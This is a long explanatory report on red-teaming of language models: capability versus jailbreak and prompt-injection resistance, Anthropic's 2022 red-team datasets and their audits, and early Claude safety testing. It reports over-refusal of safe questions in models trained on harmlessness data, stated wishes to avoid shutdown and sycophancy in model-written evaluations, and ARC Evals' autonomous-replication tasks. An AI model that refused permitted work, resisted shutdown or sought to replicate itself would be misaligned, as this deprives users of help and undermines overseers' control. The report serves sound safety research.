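Studies with human attackers are the closest successors to the 2022 experiment, though they usually compare models by general capability because companies often keep parameter counts secret. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute plots models' scores on a difficult science test against their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The R² is 0.097, meaning capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper on the competition, also concludes that there was "minimal to no consistent correlation" between capability and resistance.

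Another public competition tested agents, models that act on a user's behalf, by hiding malicious instructions in the material they read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates for the 13 models ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent, and model family and training method explained the differences better than capability. *INFUSE* (2026), which covered 19 models and 41,824 attack runs on agents, also found that greater capability did not by itself make a model robust.

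Deliberate defensive work has made a much bigger difference. AISI's testers needed about 10 minutes to find a general jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system, and more than 7 hours in another released six months later. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this testing, Davies acknowledged a slight tendency for more capable models to resist better, but attributed the 40-fold increase to companies' investment in classifiers and extra training. AISI had still broken the safeguards of every system it had tested.

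*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes an experiment with people that isolated a single property of a model. Forty red teamers attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. The model was clearly least resistant at the lowest level. The experiment varied the computation spent on each answer rather than model size, but it avoided the main flaw of the 2022 comparison. It counted how many attempts people needed to get a violation, a measure that does not come from a model used in training.

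In one large study, capability predicted resistance well. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings. Success depended on the gap between the two models' scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. On the study's median curve, an attacker succeeds on about 31 percent of requests when the target's score equals its own. The success rate is about 7 percent when the attacker scores 62 percent on the test and the target 82 percent, and about 73 percent when those scores are reversed.

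This is hard to reconcile with AISI's weak correlation, but the two studies used different attackers. Panfilov and colleagues used attackers of fixed ability, many of them weaker than their targets, while the competition drew people who could learn from one another's successes. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their capability would predict, which Panfilov and colleagues attributed to unusually heavy safety training. They excluded these models when fitting the general trend.

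The curve from Panfilov and colleagues suggests one reason why size mattered so little in 2022. They expect human red teamers to become less effective as models overtake them, and they assign a human attacker a test score of about 90 percent. All twelve versions of Anthropic's assistant would almost certainly have scored far below that, so even the largest was probably much less capable than the people attacking it. For so wide a gap, however, the curve predicts a success rate well above the 35 percent that the workers reported. Some of the difference may arise because Panfilov and colleagues recorded a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked, whereas the 2022 workers rated a single short conversation.

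## The published transcripts: contents, uses and audits

Anthropic published the transcripts on GitHub, so anyone can read the conversations behind these results and judge the attacks for themselves. Other researchers have mostly used them to train and test models. The most detailed audit covers a different Anthropic dataset in the same repository, one that people often confuse with the transcripts.

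### Two datasets in one repository

Each red-team record contains the text of one conversation, the type and size of the model, and the worker's rating of the attack from 0 to 4. It also includes the worker's short description of the plan, harmlessness scores for that description and for the worst reply, an anonymous ID for the worker, and a flag for workers hired through Upwork. A random sample of 1,000 records also has topic tags.

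These fields let a reader repeat the comparisons between models, leave out the busiest workers or score the replies with a new judge. Nobody outside Anthropic can apply the original harmlessness score to new conversations, because Ganguli and colleagues did not release the model that produced it. The demographic survey was anonymous, so nobody can test whether a worker's background affected the ratings.

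The other dataset comes from the RLHF paper that Bai and colleagues published in April 2022. They released the helpfulness part with the paper and promised to release the harmlessness part later.

| | Red-team transcripts | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Ganguli and colleagues, August 2022 | Bai and colleagues, April 2022 |
| One record | A whole conversation with ratings and scores | A conversation with two possible next replies, one marked as better |
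| Amount collected | 38,961 conversations | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons |
| Models | Twelve versions in three sizes | Almost entirely models with 52 billion parameters |
| Meaning of the label | How far the attacker thought the attack succeeded | Which of two replies a worker thought better |

A rating of 0 in the transcripts means the attacker thought the attack had failed. In the harmlessness pairs, the "better" reply is only the one the worker did not pick as more harmful. It may still be very harmful, so using these replies as model answers will train an assistant on bad examples.

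The two sets probably share many conversations. The same pool of workers produced both, and most of the harmlessness comparisons came from attacks on the prompted 52-billion-parameter model.

### What the workers asked for

Ganguli and colleagues first mapped all the attacks. They fed each transcript to the prompted 52-billion-parameter model and averaged the numbers that one of its later layers computed for each token. This gave each transcript a long list of numbers, and conversations on similar subjects had similar lists. A program called UMAP then reduced each list to a point on a flat map, keeping similar conversations close together. The researchers read samples and named the clusters by hand.

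The map showed the obvious clusters, such as attempts to get discriminatory or offensive replies. It also showed small clusters of attacks about animal abuse and subtle attempts to draw out misinformation. Requests for advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language. Because the clusters have no sharp boundaries, a map like this is better for finding themes than for measuring how common they are.

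For a rough count, the researchers turned to the follow-up review of 1,000 transcripts. Each of the three reviewers could give a transcript up to two of 20 topic tags. The researchers had drawn up the tags from published lists of harms, companies' content moderation guidelines and the 100 most harmful conversations in the data. The five commonest were:

- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
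- violence and incitement
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating
- bullying and harassment

Attacks seeking non-violent unethical behaviour had the highest success rate of these five, perhaps because such requests are subtler. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse were less common. Reviewers often used the tag "Other", which suggested to the researchers that no fixed list would cover everything.

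These counts describe what this group of workers chose to try. The instructions included a few example topics and a request to avoid obvious profanity, and both may have influenced those choices. The tagged sample also covers only two of the twelve versions of the assistant and makes up less than 3 percent of the data.

One cluster on the map contained 916 attempts to get personal information out of the assistant. Before publication, Anthropic used a regular expression, a pattern that matches text of a given form, to find addresses, phone numbers, and licence, passport and social security numbers in the data. Staff who checked a sample found that the model had made up some of these details, including an address that did not exist. Others, such as social security numbers, were hard to verify, so Anthropic removed everything the pattern matched.

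This kind of filter identifies numbers by their format, so it deletes invented ones and can miss real ones in an unusual format. Ganguli and colleagues warned that some personal details might remain. They reported collecting and releasing the same number of attacks, 38,961, and did not say how much the filter removed.

### What the data leave out

The researchers knew of several gaps in the transcripts. Nobody had tried asking for harmful code. The instructions could have suggested it, but Ganguli and colleagues had kept them loose to encourage creativity. Anthropic's own staff had also found attacks that do not appear in the data. For example, they could get the RLHF model to produce offensive text by asking it to play a malevolent character. A classifier trained only on the transcripts would have had no examples of this attack to learn from.

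Because of template attacks, the number of records overstates the variety of the data. A worker could fill many records with a single idea by asking for an insulting term for one group after another.

The most serious gap concerns requests whose answers take specialist knowledge to judge. Some workers asked for instructions for making weapons or illegal drugs, and the researchers didn't know whether those workers could tell a working answer from a plausible but useless one. They also asked workers how harmful and how "actionable" the replies were, but saw no clear signal in the results and did not report them.

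A worker may give a top rating to confident nonsense and may also overlook a dull technical detail that would help someone. The text is public, so experts could rate these conversations again, but the conversations would still contain only the questions that non-experts thought to ask and the answers of 2022 models.

As a remedy, the researchers suggested having outside organisations that specialise in particular fields attack the models. They also suggested letting crowdworkers mark attacks that needed an expert to judge them. They made this case for specialists in the crowdworker paper, a year before Anthropic described its work with biosecurity experts.

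### The decision to publish

In an appendix, Ganguli and colleagues gave their reasons for and against releasing the data. They wanted to strengthen a norm of sharing red-team findings and thought others could use the transcripts to build safety classifiers, automate red teaming and study how attacks work. Facebook's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue set, which seemed to be widely used, was also a precedent. They called their own set an order of magnitude larger, though it has about seven times as many conversations.

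The researchers also cited cost as a reason to release the transcripts. The crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000, and many research groups with the necessary skills could not have paid for such a collection. The researchers described the release as a public good, in keeping with Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit.

On the other side, they listed these risks:

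- Someone could use the data to train a deliberately harmful model.
- Critics could pick out the worst replies and bring Anthropic bad press.
- Readers could find the material distressing.
- Personal information could have slipped past the filter.
- Attackers could learn of unknown weaknesses in systems already in use.

A recent example of the first risk was "GPT-4chan", a model that an independent researcher trained and deployed in June 2022 using posts from a notoriously racist message board. The episode supports either decision, because it showed that someone could easily make a harmful model from public data and that they didn't need Anthropic's transcripts to do so.

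The researchers consulted academics and representatives of three companies that were deploying language models, who generally favoured release. Even so, they wrote that they had decided "in a vacuum" and would have preferred a neutral forum to discuss it. Most organisations have strong reasons to keep such findings private, since they may be offensive or embarrassing. Ganguli and colleagues called for a multidisciplinary community to agree on who should red team, how to protect red teamers, what to tell them and what counts as success. They also wanted shared norms for publishing the findings.

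They expected the problem to get worse as models improved, because red teaming would uncover more serious harms. The balance between the benefits and risks of publishing depends on what the transcripts contain. Insults may upset readers, but publishing an accurate answer about a dangerous technology makes that information available to them.

### How developers and researchers used the data

Anthropic was among the first to reuse its own data. For constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues started with 42,496 red-teaming prompts written by crowdworkers and had a language model write another 140,335 in the same style. The reinforcement learning stage added 491,142 more machine-written prompts, leaving about 6 percent of the total written by people.

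Bai and colleagues credited these 42,496 human prompts to the August 2022 paper. That count is higher than the number of transcripts and close to the 42,000 harmlessness comparisons in the main part of the April data. But the prompts were partial conversations, so one transcript could have supplied several, and the count is not enough to tell which set they came from.

The same researchers used the 0-to-4 ratings to train a model that predicts how harmful a whole conversation is, and used its predictions to compare assistants. They also built two small tests of whether a language model can recognise harm. In the first, the model classified the assistant's behaviour in 254 conversations as harmful or ethical. In the second, it sorted 287 examples under the nine most common tags. Larger models did better on both tests, which supported the plan to replace human judges of harm with a model. However,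 the first test included only conversations that both the attacker and an independent reviewer had placed at the same end of the scale, so it left out the borderline cases on which people often disagreed.

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta used Anthropic's published transcripts to build *Llama Guard*, a classifier that checks both users' messages and a model's replies. They kept only the first human message of each conversation and had one of Meta's models write new replies, some cooperative and some refusals. Meta's in-house red team then labelled 13,997 pairs of messages and replies by type of harm. The researchers used three quarters of the pairs for training and the rest for testing. The classifier matched or beat existing moderation tools on two public tests.

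The labels are also an independent assessment of the attacks. Meta's team judged 7,228 of the opening messages, or 52 percent, to be safe. Many attacks become harmful only after the first turn, and Meta's six categories of harm are narrower than what the crowdworkers had in mind. "Criminal planning" made up 28 percent of the messages. The category for guns and illegal weapons, which includes biological and chemical ones, had 166 messages, or 1.2 percent. A classifier trained on these messages had very few examples to learn from about biological risks, on which Anthropic consulted experts in 2023.

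Inan and colleagues cited the August 2022 paper but described its data as "human preference data about harmlessness", which fits the April pairs. The opening messages could have come from either dataset.

The preference pairs became a standard resource for training models on human feedback. Meta, for example, used the harmlessness pairs along with its own data to train a safety preference model for its Llama 2 assistants. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) reports that by late 2024 the pairs had more than 1,000 citations and had been used to train more than 200 models.

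### Audits of the preference pairs

Mauck and Mueller (2023) made the first public check, an informal one, in *Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs*. They ran the pairs through their company's error-finding software to look for mistakes in the human choices. *Value Imprint* (2024) classified the human values expressed in feedback datasets from Anthropic and OpenAI. Information seeking and wisdom or knowledge were the most common values, while prosocial and pro-democratic ones were underrepresented. This result does not show whether workers' judgements of harm were sound.

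Chehbouni and colleagues tested those judgements directly. They read 400 conversations from the harmlessness pairs to develop a set of categories, and then labelled a random 10 percent of the 42,000 replies marked as better:

| Category | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | The assistant refuses for safety reasons or explains the harm | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | The assistant fails to understand, repeats the question or writes nonsense | 44.5% |
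| Harmful | The assistant answers the harmful request or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

Only about one in eight "better" replies was an answer a developer would want an assistant to learn. With about 4,200 replies in the sample, chance could move these shares by only a percentage point or two. Human judgement is a larger source of doubt, because the researchers labelled the conversations themselves, with only one person labelling each.

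Bai and colleagues had warned that continuing each conversation from the worse reply produced poor data for teaching good behaviour, and the audit shows the extent of the problem.

Grouping the attackers' prompts into ten topics revealed another weakness. Some groups covered theft, violence and racist language, but one consisted of irrelevant questions, such as what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset has no severity labels, so a silly question counts as much as a request for help with a violent crime.

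Chehbouni and colleagues then tested what models learn from the pairs. They chose three small, older models with little or no previous safety training, so that any change would come from this data. They trained one copy of each on the helpfulness pairs alone, one on the full set, and one on a filtered set without prompts that contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The test was XSTest, which mixes unsafe questions with safe ones that merely sound dangerous. Copies trained on helpfulness alone refused at most 1.4 percent of either kind. The others refused far more:

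| Model | Safe questions refused, full set | Safe, filtered set | Unsafe questions refused, full set | Unsafe, filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

Training on the harmlessness pairs made models refuse more unsafe questions, but also many safe ones. The rate of needless refusals varied with the group a question mentioned. GPT-2 trained on the full set refused 92 percent of safe questions containing "African American" and 20 percent of those containing "older". Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness part of the data, and "old" and "young" more often in the helpfulness part, so a model could learn to treat a group's name as a sign of danger.

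Results from the filtered set partly support this explanation. For GPT-2 and OPT, but not for Pythia, filtering reduced refusals of safe questions proportionally more than refusals of unsafe ones. The researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the trained models often apologised for not understanding, so some of the counted refusals may have been confusion. The models could easily have learned this from the 44.5 percent of replies that were unhelpful.

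Finally, the researchers surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the April 2022 work. Fewer than half were about safety, and most of the 100 used the data as a general benchmark for learning from preferences or cited the work as background. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, usually as an unavoidable consequence of making models safe. Chehbouni and colleagues think much of the trade-off comes from poor data and a vague idea of harm. The constitutional AI paper partly supports this view, since Bai and colleagues suspected that asking workers to pick the more harmful reply had contributed to their assistant's evasiveness.

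This audit covered the pairs, so its percentages don't apply to the 38,961 transcripts. The transcripts do share the loose definition of harm, because the same workers had the same freedom to decide what it meant.

### Newer datasets and methods

Later collections usually start from a list of harms and gather prompts to match. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024, 59 of them from that year. They found a shift from broad red-team collections like Anthropic's towards structured benchmarks and tests of a single problem. About a fifth of the datasets released since 2023 consisted entirely of machine-written questions. Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 reused existing material, and one earlier set of harmful questions came entirely from Anthropic's harmlessness pairs.

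*LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an openly documented model with 65 billion parameters. Its developers had six annotators write about 1,200 prompts to fit a list of more than 120 kinds of harm, and added newer public datasets. This supplies the missing definitions and gives more even coverage, but it doesn't add specialist knowledge, because the "expert" annotators' stated qualification was a bachelor's degree. *OneShield* (2025) lists Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard as classifiers alongside Llama Guard. WildGuard was trained on a mixture of synthetic and real-world data.

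By 2026, researchers comparing models' resistance to attack mostly used fixed sets of harmful requests, published jailbreaks, automated attackers and public competitions. The 2026 competition on AI agents collected about seven times as many attempts as Anthropic's crowdworkers had made. But conversations between people and models remain scarce in the open datasets. Röttger and colleagues found that about half of the 144 datasets were handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them. They cited Anthropic's transcripts as one of the few sets in which people had interacted more naturally with a model.

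## Testing before and around the first Claude releases

Ganguli and colleagues published enough about their 2022 experiment for outsiders to check much of it. Anthropic has released far less about how it tested the models it went on to sell. The public record of that testing consists of interviews given years later, two launch announcements, a few figures from a model card (a developer's description of a model's purpose, training and test results) and some work by outsiders. These sources cover different versions of Claude, so their results can't be combined into a safety record for any one model.

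### The unreleased model of 2022

Anthropic finished training a new chatbot in the summer of 2022. According to Perrigo's TIME magazine profile *Inside Anthropic* (2024), the team working on the model was in awe of it and named it Claude. Dario Amodei had never seen a chatbot nearly as powerful, but he worried about the consequences of releasing it and chose to continue internal safety testing instead. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

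Perrigo's account draws on three days at Anthropic's headquarters and interviews with Amodei and nine senior employees. It is good evidence that the company withheld the model, but it doesn't describe the safety tests or their results. None of the twelve versions in the crowdworker study is known to be this model, so that study's results can't be assumed to apply to it.

Amodei gave a fuller reason on a podcast in February 2026, as NDTV reported. He said Anthropic had feared that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once another company had released its own chatbot, he thought the race had started and saw no further reason to wait. By this account, a competitor's launch rather than a test result cleared the way for Claude's release, so the delay is little evidence of whether the testers had found anything dangerous.

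People still disagree about whether holding back slowed anyone down. Amodei said in 2026 that the world "probably" gained a few months, and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI as a result. Perrigo put the likely cost to the company at billions of dollars. A gain of a few months roughly matches the gap between Amodei's decision and the launch of ChatGPT. But that estimate depends on the untestable assumption that a chatbot from a startup of about 50 people would have set off the same rush of investment as ChatGPT did.

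Many people in the AI safety community took the decision to keep Claude private as a sign that Anthropic would put safety ahead of money and acclaim. Others doubted that it had achieved much. Some suspected that people at OpenAI had seen or heard about Claude, and that this encouraged them to build ChatGPT. No public evidence supports this suspicion, and even if it were true, OpenAI made its own choice to launch a public product. Keeping a model private avoids public excitement, but competitors can still react to what they learn about it. Perrigo also reports a broader criticism that Anthropic increases competitive pressure by building frontier models at all.

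### The closed trial and the March 2023 launch

Before announcing Claude's general release on 14 March 2023, Anthropic spent some months testing it in a closed alpha with invited partners, including the note-taking software maker Notion, the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that the trial had let it "carefully test out our systems in the wild".

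The announcement's only claim about harm is that early customers found Claude "much less likely to produce harmful outputs". Anthropic didn't say which product the customers were comparing it with, how many harmful outputs they had seen or what they had asked. The customers it quoted discussed other qualities. Quora's users liked the natural conversation, and Robin AI, a contract-editing company, praised the drafting. Juni Learning, an online education company, had compared Claude with competing models on how well they answered students' questions.

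The seller selected this customer feedback, and it mostly concerns ordinary use. A company that wants help with contracts has little reason to spend hours trying to provoke its assistant. Even a perfect record in ordinary use would not rule out a significant failure rate. If one in 1,000 conversations produced a harmful reply, a customer would still have about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent conversations (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a customer who saw none could not confidently rule out that rate. At that rate, a million conversations would produce about 1,000 harmful replies, even without deliberate attacks.

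Anthropic does not appear to have published a model card for the first Claude. In a later policy statement, *Model reporting and information sharing*, the company promised a card with every future model and named Claude 2's as its most recent. That card came out in July 2023, four months after the first Claude launched.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day as Claude and published much more about its testing. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes gains in factual accuracy and "adherence to desired behavior" from training after the main run. The 98-page document includes a 60-page system card on the model's risks and OpenAI's safety work. Willison (2023), who blogs about language models, singled out the report's examples of harmful outputs from before and after OpenAI's attempts to suppress them. Willison added Claude to that day's entries only in February 2026, to complete a list of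 model releases.

Readers of OpenAI's report could look at particular failures that OpenAI had chosen to print and judge whether the later training had helped, while Anthropic's announcement gave them only customers' impressions. This difference in disclosure doesn't show which company had tested more thoroughly or had the safer model.

### ARC Evals and autonomous replication

Anthropic let outsiders test its models. Its *Red teaming and model evaluations* lists evaluations by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and by HELM, a Stanford University project that runs many language models through the same benchmarks. It also mentions a contractor that tested for misuse relevant to national security.

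ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became the independent organisation METR. Its first public note on Claude and GPT-4, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (METR, 2023), is dated 17 March, three days after both models launched, so at least some of the work probably came before the launches. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) gave detailed results later that year, from tests of Claude 1.3, an updated version of Claude.

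The crowdworkers had tried to get harmful text out of a model. ARC Evals asked whether a model could keep itself running and spread without human help. The researchers called this "autonomous replication and adaptation", and their definition requires a system to do all of the following on its own:

- make money
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install itself on new machines and improve itself
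- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another

Their concern was that nobody could easily limit the harm from a system that had made thousands of copies of itself outside human control.

A language model only produces text, so the researchers connected each model to a program that carried out the actions it wrote and returned the results, and called the combination an agent. They built three agents on GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. The tasks ranged from finding information in a file system to work that the researchers thought was nearly as hard as replication itself. A person marked each attempt as complete, partially complete or not complete.

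| Agent | Tasks completed | Partially completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, release version, simple program | 2 of 12 | 2 |
| GPT-4, pre-release version, program that can browse and delegate | 1 of 12 | 1 |
| GPT-4, release version, program that can browse and delegate | 4 of 12 | 0 |
| Claude 1.3, program that can browse and delegate | 2 of 12 | 0 |

All four agents completed the file search. Claude's only other success was looking up a figure on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the eight hardest tasks. In one of these, the Claude agent had to make sure the program it depended on would restart after a failure. It guessed the program's location incorrectly, then gave a command that would have shut the agent down if the researchers had not been using a simulated copy.

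Kinniment and colleagues concluded that all four agents were far from being able to replicate on their own. They also thought it highly unlikely that casual users of these versions could come close without fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples. The test's design supports this conclusion. The researchers chose tasks that were easier than replication, so a system that could replicate in the real world should have managed most of them. The testers also overrode refusals to measure what the models could do, so refusals don't explain the failures.

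The conclusion would be wrong if the same models could have succeeded with better preparation, which the researchers had limited means of testing. They had not fine-tuned the models to fix their weaknesses. The 48 reported runs include only one attempt by each agent at each task. Many attempts ended with the agent stuck in a repetitive loop, which small changes to the setup might have prevented. ARC Evals wrote on its website at the time that its methods were not yet robust and that it had not completed what it considered an authoritative evaluation of any model.

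The results for the two versions of GPT-4 also suggest that outsiders who test an unfinished model may underestimate the one that customers get. With nearly the same program, the pre-release version completed one of 12 tasks and the release version completed four. Between the two versions, OpenAI had trained the model to be more helpful and harmless, without aiming to improve its performance on such tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier version could read less text at once and the number of tasks was small.

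Kinniment and colleagues did not think their tests gave good assurance about the next generation of models, such as ones trained with 100 times the effective computing power, unless someone also tested those models partway through training.

### Tests written by language models

Three months before Claude's launch, researchers at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), a study of the opinions and preferences that models express, rather than the capabilities that ARC Evals measured. Ethan Perez, who had earlier led the DeepMind project on automated red teaming, led the team. The researchers had language models write questions about a chosen behaviour, such as giving in to a user's opinions, and label the answer that would display it. They could then put the questions to any model and count how often it gave that answer.

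In the simplest version, a model wrote yes-or-no questions. More elaborate versions used several rounds of writing and filtering. The team produced 154 datasets with these methods. Crowdworkers who checked the questions rated them highly relevant and agreed with 90 to 100 percent of the labels.

According to the paper's abstract, several behaviours got worse in larger models. These models more often repeated a user's preferred answer back to them, which the researchers called sycophancy, and more often expressed a wish to acquire resources or preserve their goals. More RLHF also made some behaviours worse. Models trained with more of it expressed stronger views on gun rights and immigration and a greater wish to avoid being shut down. Hubinger, a co-author, wrote in the post *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that most of the measures generally rose with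 both model size and the amount of RLHF. Hubinger regarded many of these behaviours as preconditions for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue different goals later.

These findings complicate the results of the crowdworker experiment, in which larger RLHF models got better harmlessness scores. Few crowdworkers would have noticed an assistant that agreed too readily with its user. The same training can improve a model on one safety test and make it worse on another, so a company that runs only the first test will miss the decline.

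A model's answers to these questions are weak evidence of what it would do. It may say it wants to avoid shutdown because it has learned to imitate people or fictional robots that say so. The crowdworkers' agreement with the labels shows that the questions were about the right subject, but not that the answers predict behaviour. A stated wish to keep running would also be different from the ability to do so, and Claude 1.3 later failed a test of that ability, the restart task.

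The study used Anthropic's research models, so its results don't transfer directly to the product. Credo AI's *Anthropic Claude* (2023), a risk profile from a company that sells AI governance software, warned that the released Claude probably differed in critical ways from the models in Anthropic's papers. According to the Claude 2 model card, which the profile quotes, some of the human feedback used to fine-tune Claude was data that Anthropic had already published with its RLHF and red-teaming research.

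### The harmful-prompt test of Claude 2

When Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023, it reported that the model was "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3. The figure came from an automated test that scored the models' replies to a "large representative set of harmful prompts", and staff regularly checked the results by hand.

A model could be called twice as good whether it cut its harmful replies from 40 percent to 20 or from 2 percent to 1, so the ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. The model card contained more detail. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version*, Anthropic tried 328 harmful prompts, including some common jailbreaks from the internet, and judged four of Claude 2's replies to be harmful.

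Four failures in 328 prompts is a rate of 1.2 percent. With so few failures, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 3 percent even if the prompts were a random sample of the harmful requests people make.

If the announcement refers to these 328 prompts, "2x better" could mean two very different things:

- Claude 2 gave half as many harmful replies, so Claude 1.3 gave about 8.
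- Claude 2 gave twice as many harmless replies, so Claude 1.3 gave 162 harmless ones and 166 harmful ones.

The second reading is closer to Anthropic's wording, but the first seems more likely, because it would be surprising for Anthropic to sell a model that failed half the time. On the first reading, though, the improvement could easily be due to chance. Even in the case most favourable to Claude 2, its four failures would all be among Claude 1.3's eight, so the models would differ on only four prompts. If the two models were equally good, all four differences would favour the same model one time in eight. A larger set of prompts, or several replies to each one, would have given a clearer result.

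Anthropic did not identify the automated judge in its announcement. If it was a preference model like the one used to train Claude, the test would have the same weakness as the harmlessness scores of 2022. Anthropic's manual checks would reduce this problem, but how much depends on how many replies the staff read. The choice of jailbreaks also matters, because a developer can train a model against those already common on the internet. Resisting them is therefore weaker evidence of safety than resisting an attacker who invents new ones.

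A model can also pass a test of harmful prompts by refusing too much. Gizmodo reported that Claude 2 refused to invent bullying nicknames and withstood a few well-known tricks, but also refused to write a poem, a story or a news article. Anthropic had advertised the model as able to write stories of up to a few thousand tokens, so Gizmodo's few attempts may not have been typical. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude 2 might appear more accurate partly because it declined to answer certain prompts. A test like XSTest would have measured how often it refused harmless requests.

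Anthropic's next model card, the *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*, covers an update to Claude 2 and reports tests of honesty and of work with long documents. One test used 150 factual questions and counted wrong answers separately from admissions of uncertainty. Claude 2.1 was much more likely than Claude 2 to admit that it didn't know. The appendix gives no new figures for harmful prompts, so it doesn't help establish a trend.

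### The public event at DEF CON

In August 2023, members of the public attacked models from Anthropic and its competitors at DEF CON, a large computer security conference in Las Vegas. In a White House post, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called the exercise the first public event of its kind. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised it. According to their Business Wire press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, Anthropic took part along with Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

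The event brought in far more people than the crowdworker experiment and gave each of them much less time. In two and a half days, 2,244 participants held about 17,000 conversations, or roughly eight each, compared with an average of 120 for Anthropic's crowdworkers. A short event with many newcomers is good for finding problems that people can run into quickly, but less suited to finding attacks that take long practice or specialist knowledge.

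OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the main findings of the organisers' report. The conversations covered 21 topics, which the analysts sorted into factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity. The most successful strategies looked much like ordinary use, such as asking a model to play a role or write a story. In most cases a model's reply was about as harmful as the user's message, and in a few cases the model calmed the conversation down. Staff from Cohere and Google, two of the companies with models in the event, helped write the report.

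ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* noted that the report did not claim to settle how common such failures are. Readers can learn even less about Claude in particular from the results, because the dataset does not label conversations by company. Even with labels, a comparison would have been unfair, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied complete systems with extra layers of protection.

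Participants who wrote as if they were authorities on a subject could get models to agree with false statements. This resembles the sycophancy that Anthropic's model-written tests had measured eight months earlier, but the published data can't show whether Anthropic's model was among those that agreed.

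## The 2023 biology project: what the experts did and what was reported

In 2023, before DEF CON, Anthropic spent six months working with biosecurity experts. Unlike most DEF CON visitors, they could judge whether a model's answers to technical biology questions were correct. The two first-hand accounts of that work, Amodei's Senate testimony of 25 July and the company's post of the next day, give conclusions but almost no data.

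### How the experts worked

Anthropic called its method "frontier threats red teaming" and used biology as a test project. It wanted to estimate the current level of risk and to develop a procedure that it could repeat in other subjects. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Experts and Anthropic staff define threat models. A threat model is an account of who might do what harm, by what means, and what help would matter to them. Here it has to settle which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate and how frequent a model's answers must be before they matter.
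2. Specialists in the subject and in language models spend at least 100 hours probing the model. The subject specialists may first have to learn how to talk to it and how to jailbreak it.
3. Staff turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests that they can run again on later models.

The biology project started from a definition of harm that included how reliable the answers had to be, whereas the crowdworkers of 2022 had decided for themselves what counted as harmful. Suppose a task depends on eight answers and the user can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If the model gets each answer right 90 percent of the time, all eight will be right 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸). If it gets each right half the time, the figure is 0.4 percent. A model can therefore give some impressive answers and still be of little use for the whole task, and a moderate gain in reliability can make a large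 difference.

The experts spent more than 150 hours on biology, or about four working weeks for one person. Anthropic did not say whether it had counted each expert's time separately. The crowdworkers' 38,961 attacks would have taken about 3,900 hours at ten conversations an hour. The biology project was much smaller, but its testers could tell whether technical answers were correct.

The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring that Anthropic runs on its public products. They still had to jailbreak the model, so it had probably kept at least some of its training to refuse. That training may have hidden some of the information the model could provide.

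Anthropic did not say which model the experts tested. Claude was still in closed testing in late January, six months before the post, and Claude 2 came out two weeks before it. The experts may well have seen more than one version, so the findings can't be attributed to a particular release.

### Gryphon Scientific's part

Anthropic's post refers only to "top biosecurity experts". Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), citing the post, identified them as Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity research firm Anthropic had hired for the 150 hours. Gryphon is probably also the unnamed contractor Anthropic mentioned in its policy statement on red teaming.

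*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, contains a fuller account than Anthropic gave. According to Casagrande, Gryphon had worked with developers of language models since February 2023, and Anthropic had first contacted the firm. Gryphon's staff on the work had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. They wrote several dozen questions about knowledge that a malicious person would probably lack.

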